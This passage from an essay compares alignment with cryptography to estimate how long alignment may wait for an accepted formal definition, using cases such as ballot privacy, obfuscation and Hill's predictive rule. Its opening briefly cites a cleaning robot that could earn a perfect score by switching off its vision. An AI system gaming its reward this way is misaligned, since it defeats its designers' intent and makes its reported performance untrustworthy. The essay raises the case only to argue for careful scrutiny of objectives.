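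But a search can find a loophole without any intent behind it. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot, for example, could get a perfect score by switching off its vision. Designers choose the score and the training data, so they have good reason to examine both as suspiciously as a cryptographer examines a scheme. This reply seems right, but it shows only that both tasks need the same kind of care, not that they take similar amounts of time.

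Removing the adversary could also make a definition harder to write. A cryptographic definition covers every strategy, so nobody has to predict what attackers will probably do. Rogaway argues that "simple, pessimistic definitions" are often better than more faithful ones for this reason. Without an adversary, someone has to describe which situations a system will encounter and how often, and nobody has such a description for a general-purpose assistant. Villa and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a worst-case definition even for normal use.

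Another objection is that cryptographers started with clearer goals. Diffie and Hellman, for example, could point to a signature on paper. This clarity is easy to exaggerate, since Katz and Lindell's students keep giving wrong definitions of encryption, and for years nobody noticed that authenticated encryption needed a definition. But cryptographers did agree about examples. Once someone pointed out that a scheme could leak whether a salary was above $100,000, everyone agreed that the scheme was insecure and that any definition it satisfied was wrong.

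People who work on alignment often disagree about specific examples, such as when an assistant should refuse a request, so they have far fewer agreed cases to test a proposed definition against. The comparison with cryptography is therefore reasonable for goals like resisting manipulation or protecting training data, where people mostly agree on what counts as a failure, but much weaker for goals that require judging whether an outcome is good.

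### Definitions as inventions

Even for similar goals, the gaps might not carry over to another field. Rogaway thinks people invent definitions and could have invented different ones. He suspects that many of the more rigorous cryptographers instead believe a notion like secure encryption reflects mathematical reality, and that researchers discover it.

If researchers discover definitions, a gap mostly measures how hard the definition was to find, and similar goals should have similar gaps. If researchers invent definitions, a gap also includes the time a community took to want a definition and to develop the habits needed to write one. Six gaps from a single community would then be better evidence about that community than about others.

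Rogaway's most telling example is the hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short string of, say, 160 bits. A collision is two messages that produce the same string. Collisions must exist, because there are twice as many 161-bit messages as 160-bit strings, but users rely on nobody being able to find one. No hash function can meet the obvious definition of security, that no efficient algorithm outputs a collision, because for any collision there is a short program that prints it. The definition covers that program even if nobody knows which program it is.

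In 1987 Ivan Damgård dealt with this by defining security for a whole family of hash functions, from which the user picks one at random. A short program can contain a collision for one member of the family but not for all of them. As a student, Rogaway found the need for families "incontrovertible". Yet the hash functions people used, such as SHA-1, didn't belong to a family. In 2006 he pointed out that cryptographers could keep using single functions if they worded their theorems differently. A theorem could give an explicit procedure for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision, instead of proving that a collision-finding algorithm exists. Theorists were used to proving existence and hadn't seen the alternative for 19 years.

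Separate researchers reached equivalent definitions of encryption, and later of authenticated encryption, which is some evidence that such definitions are discovered rather than invented. But the researchers had similar training, so they might have invented similar things. Most plausibly, mathematics limits which definitions will work, and a community's interests determine when anyone looks for them.

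When alignment gets a definition therefore depends heavily on who works on it. Many are machine-learning engineers, who usually judge a system by testing it, and researchers can make a lot of progress with tests before they feel the need for a definition. RESI is an attempt to bring cryptographers' habits into the field. If it succeeds, the wait could be shorter than the six gaps suggest. Otherwise, the wait could continue indefinitely without most engineers minding.

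### One start date or several

Uncertain start dates matter more for alignment than for cryptography. The uncertain start date for authenticated encryption doesn't change the median of the six gaps, but the start date chosen for alignment determines whether the gaps give any forecast at all.

If alignment is a family of goals, each goal should have its own start date, as each of the six primitives does. For avoiding side effects, that date could be 2016, when Amodei and colleagues presented it as a separate research problem. Alignment as a whole may be more like security as a whole, which cryptographers never defined, than like a single primitive such as signatures.

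### Goals missing from the list

All six primitives are on the list because they have accepted definitions, or at least an accepted core. Estimating a typical wait from them therefore leaves out any primitives that still lack an accepted definition, including any that researchers gave up on defining.

Work on defining privacy in electronic voting is unfinished. Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, trace the discussion to David Chaum in 1981 and the earliest definitions to Josh Benaloh and colleagues in the mid-1980s. Privacy is hard to define here because the result itself can reveal votes, as it does when every voter chooses the same candidate. A definition has to allow whatever the result reveals and forbid any other leak, even though officials must also publish evidence that they counted correctly.

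In another survey titled *SoK*, from 2015, David Bernhard, Véronique Cortier and three colleagues reviewed the game-based definitions of ballot privacy and found none of them satisfactory. Voting systems that clearly leaked votes could meet some of the definitions. One definition was so strict that any system meeting it had to let officials announce any result that fitted the number of ballots, so nobody could verify the count. Others worked only for certain kinds of election or covered only certain leaks. Bernhard and colleagues proposed a new definition and proved that a version of Helios, a system used in real elections, met it.

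That did not settle the matter, because researchers disagree about the adversary's powers. In an early version of Helios, a ballot for an election between A, B and C held an encrypted 1 or 0 for A and another for B. Anyone could turn an encrypted vote for A into one for B by swapping the two. Suppose everyone knows that one of Alice and Bob voted for A and the other for B, and Mallory submits a copy of Alice's ballot with the two encrypted numbers swapped. If A then beats B by two votes to one, Alice must have voted for B.

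According to *Is your vote truly secret?* (2023), whether a definition has to exclude ballots that people can alter like this depends on whether the adversary can intercept ballots and control the public board that displays them. *Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy* (Cortier, Lallemand and Warinschi, 2020) described a spectrum of definitions for adversaries who can tamper with the board, and *Protecting the Privacy of Voters* (Fraser and Quaglia, 2020) offered several more. Keeler and Smyth prefer a definition by Smyth, which they consider the strongest.

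Coercion resistance is even harder to define. It should prevent voters from proving how they voted, even if they cooperate with someone threatening them. Keeler and Smyth report that a survey of four prominent definitions found three unsuitable.

If ballot privacy has no accepted definition, its wait has lasted at least 45 years. One could argue that it has an accepted core, since most of the definitions depend on whether an adversary can tell apart two ways honest voters might have voted. Dating that core to Benaloh's work would give a gap of about five years. The same choice arose with key exchange, but the case for calling ballot privacy unfinished is stronger because several of its rival definitions fail at their basic purpose.

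Other goals acquired a definition that turned out to be unachievable. Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that people can run it but learn nothing else from its code. Diffie and Hellman suggested in 1976 that something like this could turn a shared-key cipher into a public-key one. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues studied a natural definition called virtual black-box obfuscation, which requires the scrambled code to be no more useful than the ability to run the program and see its answers.

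Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Roughly, their counterexample is a program that outputs a secret when given a working copy of itself. Anyone with the scrambled code has such a copy, but someone who can only choose inputs and see the outputs doesn't. They also proposed a weaker definition, which requires only that if two programs have the same length and do the same thing, their scrambled versions can't be told apart. Later researchers adopted this definition, so the gap from the 1976 suggestion is 25 years.

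Adding ballot privacy and obfuscation raises the median wait for an accepted definition from 10 years to between 12 and 14.5. These two are not a random sample either, because they came from a deliberate search for difficult cases. But their effect shows how much the median depends on who compiles the list, and no complete list of unfinished and abandoned goals exists.

Ballot privacy may be the closest of these cases to alignment. Its requirements can conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness can, and what counts as a failure depends on rules that someone else has to supply.

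### Faster proofs and slower definitions

Mathematical research moves faster now than it did in the 1980s. In autumn 2026, AI solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, within two months, as *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) recounts. On 6 October alone, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). If definitions came nearly this fast, decade-long gaps would be useless as a guide.

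Proving theorems is only part of mathematics, however. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warned that producing answers ever faster could harm that understanding. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao divides problem solving into stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, persuading other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. He considers the last stage the slowest and the one AI can help with least, because it requires broad agreement.

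The gaps measured here end when the winning definition first appears, however long people then take to accept it. For comparison with those gaps, whether AI can help people write a definition of alignment matters more than whether it can help them agree on one. Tao's analysis might imply that the need for broad agreement will limit how much AI shortens alignment's wait, but Tao says that building theories needs a separate analysis.

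So far AI seems to be worse at definitions than at proofs. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) reaches that conclusion about physics. It also points out that a computer can check whether a proof follows from its definitions but not whether the definitions express what the physicist meant. Lindell's Bluetooth proof had the same kind of weakness.

*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to write formal definitions that later results can use. AI agents translated 102 definitions from introductory texts in eight areas, such as random walks and error-correcting codes, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Another agent then tried to use those definitions to state 410 further results, from basic properties up to research level. Only 25 to 50 percent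 of the sets of definitions worked for all the later statements in their area. Clarifying the textbook wording first, for example by spelling out unstated assumptions, raised the rate to as much as 77.5 percent.

Those percentages may soon be out of date, since Pan and colleagues relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models already outperform. The effect of clearer wording is more informative. The agents were translating concepts that mathematicians already understood, and they did much better once someone had stated exactly what the words meant, which nobody has yet done for much of alignment.

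Gangloff (2026) argues in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that inventing a concept is a different ability from proving theorems, and that progress in one may not carry over to the other. His main example is Turing, who defined computation in 1936 by describing a human clerk following fixed rules. Turing first had to see that the clerk's work could be described mathematically, rather than search through a list of possible definitions. Gangloff thinks current AI systems rarely notice that a practice can be described this way unless someone points to it, though he presents his explanation for this as a conjecture.

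If he is right, this obstacle should matter less for alignment, because people have been pointing to it for decades. More optimistically, Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, predicted in July 2026 that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose "insightful definitions" as well as proofs, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed with their tools. If so, they may come to accept definitions that no person wrote.

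The history of the six primitives suggests that AI could save time in checking proofs and definitions. A fast theorem prover might have exposed the mistake in the argument against provably secure signatures sooner, and shown sooner that the rival definitions of encryption were equivalent. AI could also test a proposed definition by searching for absurd schemes that satisfy it. But key exchange and authenticated encryption went so long without definitions largely because of inattention, and faster proofs would not have helped until someone asked for a definition.

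Alignment already has plenty of attention, so AI's help is more relevant to it than it would have been to those two primitives. Work on alignment will probably move faster than work on the six primitives did, which would make a forecast based on their gaps too long. Nobody can yet say by how much, because AI more clearly speeds up testing definitions than agreeing on what they should mean.

### Ranking a seventh case

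Setting these doubts aside for a moment, we can calculate what the six gaps would imply. With so few cases, the safest approach is to use only their order. The statistician Bruce Hill proposed a rule for this in 1968. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) states it as follows: if $n$ earlier values divide the number line into $n+1$ intervals, the next value has the same probability of falling in each of them,

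$$\Pr[X_{n+1} \text{ falls in interval } j] = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The six gaps divide the possible waiting times into seven intervals. Treating these intervals as equally likely gives a seventh case a 1/7 chance of outlasting all six. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) explains that this rule is attractive because it doesn't require choosing a model of how the values are distributed.

Alignment has already waited for some time, which raises this probability. Suppose it has waited $t$ years and $m$ of the six gaps are longer than $t$. There are $m$ intervals entirely above $t$, and $t$ itself lies somewhere inside another. The chance of waiting longer than $t$ is therefore between $m/7$ and $(m+1)/7$. Dividing 1/7 by this gives

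$$\frac{1}{m+1} \leq \Pr[\text{outlasts all six} \mid \text{has waited } t \text{ years}] \leq \frac{1}{m}$$

A start in 2016, for instance, gives a wait of 10 years so far. Three gaps are longer, those for multiparty computation, key exchange and authenticated encryption, so the chance of outlasting all six is between 1/4 and 1/3. The other start dates give very different answers:

| Start event | Years waited by December 2026 | Longer gaps, $m$ | Chance of outlasting all six |
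|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's warning, 1960 | 66 | 0 | has already done so |
| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | 25 | 0 | has already done so |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | 10 | 3 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| InstructGPT, 2022, compared with gaps from proposal | 4 | 5 | 1/6 to 1/5 |
| InstructGPT, 2022, compared with gaps from deployment | 4 | 2 | 1/3 to 1/2 |

The last row is the fairer comparison for 2022, because 2022 is a deployment date. Only key exchange and authenticated encryption went longer between deployment and an accepted definition than alignment has gone since 2022.

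Counting from 2001, the best-supported proposal date, the six gaps give no forecast for alignment. Alignment has already waited longer than any of the six primitives did, and Hill's rule can't be used to estimate how far a new gap is likely to exceed the longest one, so the wait could end next year or last another century. The long wait also doesn't show that alignment is a different kind of case, because a seventh case of the same kind would have a one-in-seven chance of having the longest wait.

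Even counting from 2016, the forecast is vague. The chance that alignment would still lack an accepted definition in 2033, after 17 years, is anywhere from 1/4 to 2/3. Most of that range comes from not knowing whether authenticated encryption took 12 years or 23. If research on definitions went five times as fast from now on, the seven years of work between now and 2033 would take about 17 months.

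The choice of cases also has a large effect. If authenticated encryption took 23 years, the six primitives give a new case a 1/7 chance of taking longer than that. Adding ballot privacy and obfuscation makes eight cases, two of them longer than 23 years, and raises the chance to 3/9, or 1/3. If key exchange also still lacks an accepted definition, the chance rises to 4/9, and alignment's 25 years would look fairly ordinary.

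Hill's rule assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the numbers we have no more reason to expect the longest wait from one case than from another. That is hard to believe here, because most people who know both fields would expect alignment to take longer than signatures. So 1/7 is probably too low a starting point for the chance that alignment takes longer than all six. The six cases also share people and ideas, and the list includes only waits that have ended.

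Statisticians have extended the rule to waits whose length is known only within limits, such as the 12 to 23 years for authenticated encryption, or a wait that has not ended. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) gives a standard condition for this extension, that the time of the observation must not depend on how long the wait turns out to be. Alignment does not meet this condition, because people are asking about its base rate while it is still undefined and would not be asking if someone had settled the definition in 2015.

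The wait for a definition of alignment may already be over, because one of the existing candidates could later be accepted, as the 1982 definition of encryption was. If assistance games were accepted, the wait would have ended in 2016, and every calculation that treats it as unfinished would be wrong.

### Practices that waited for a theory

Six cases are few, so another option is to look outside cryptography at practices that began before anyone defined their basic ideas. People gambled with dice for thousands of years before Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to calculate odds in 1654. Mathematicians used probability for another 279 years before Andrey Kolmogorov published the axioms that are now standard.

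Mathematics has a similar history, with waits much longer than even 66 years. Tao notes that for centuries mathematicians proved theorems about numbers and sets without feeling a need to define these objects or proof itself. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) dates the rigorous definition of proof to David Hilbert, about a hundred years ago, and mentions that Alonzo Church and Turing defined computable functions in the same period.

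The waits look much shorter if counted from when the lack of a definition began to cause trouble. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in informal set theory in 1901, and Tao dates the resulting crisis to roughly 1900 to 1930. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given logical statement is provable. Proving that no such procedure exists required a definition of "mechanical procedure", which Church and Turing supplied within eight years.

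So far the lack of a definition of alignment has not stopped anyone from training or selling AI systems. In that respect alignment is more like gambling than like Hilbert and Ackermann's problem, and this suggests a longer wait for a definition. A serious failure that engineers could trace to the missing definition might change this, much as Russell's paradox did for set theory.

The wider class also includes definitions that came before the technology that used them. Turing defined computation before general-purpose electronic computers existed, and George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1854, long before engineers used it to design circuits. Rogaway thinks practice leads theory at least as often as the reverse, but he offers this as his own experience and doesn't count cases. Without a count, the wider class supports almost any forecast, from a definition that comes decades early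 to one that takes millennia.

Comparisons with other fields have the same selection problem as the six primitives. Gambling is a familiar example because mathematicians eventually developed probability theory. Medicine rarely appears in such comparisons because it still has no accepted mathematical definition of health, so its wait has no end date.
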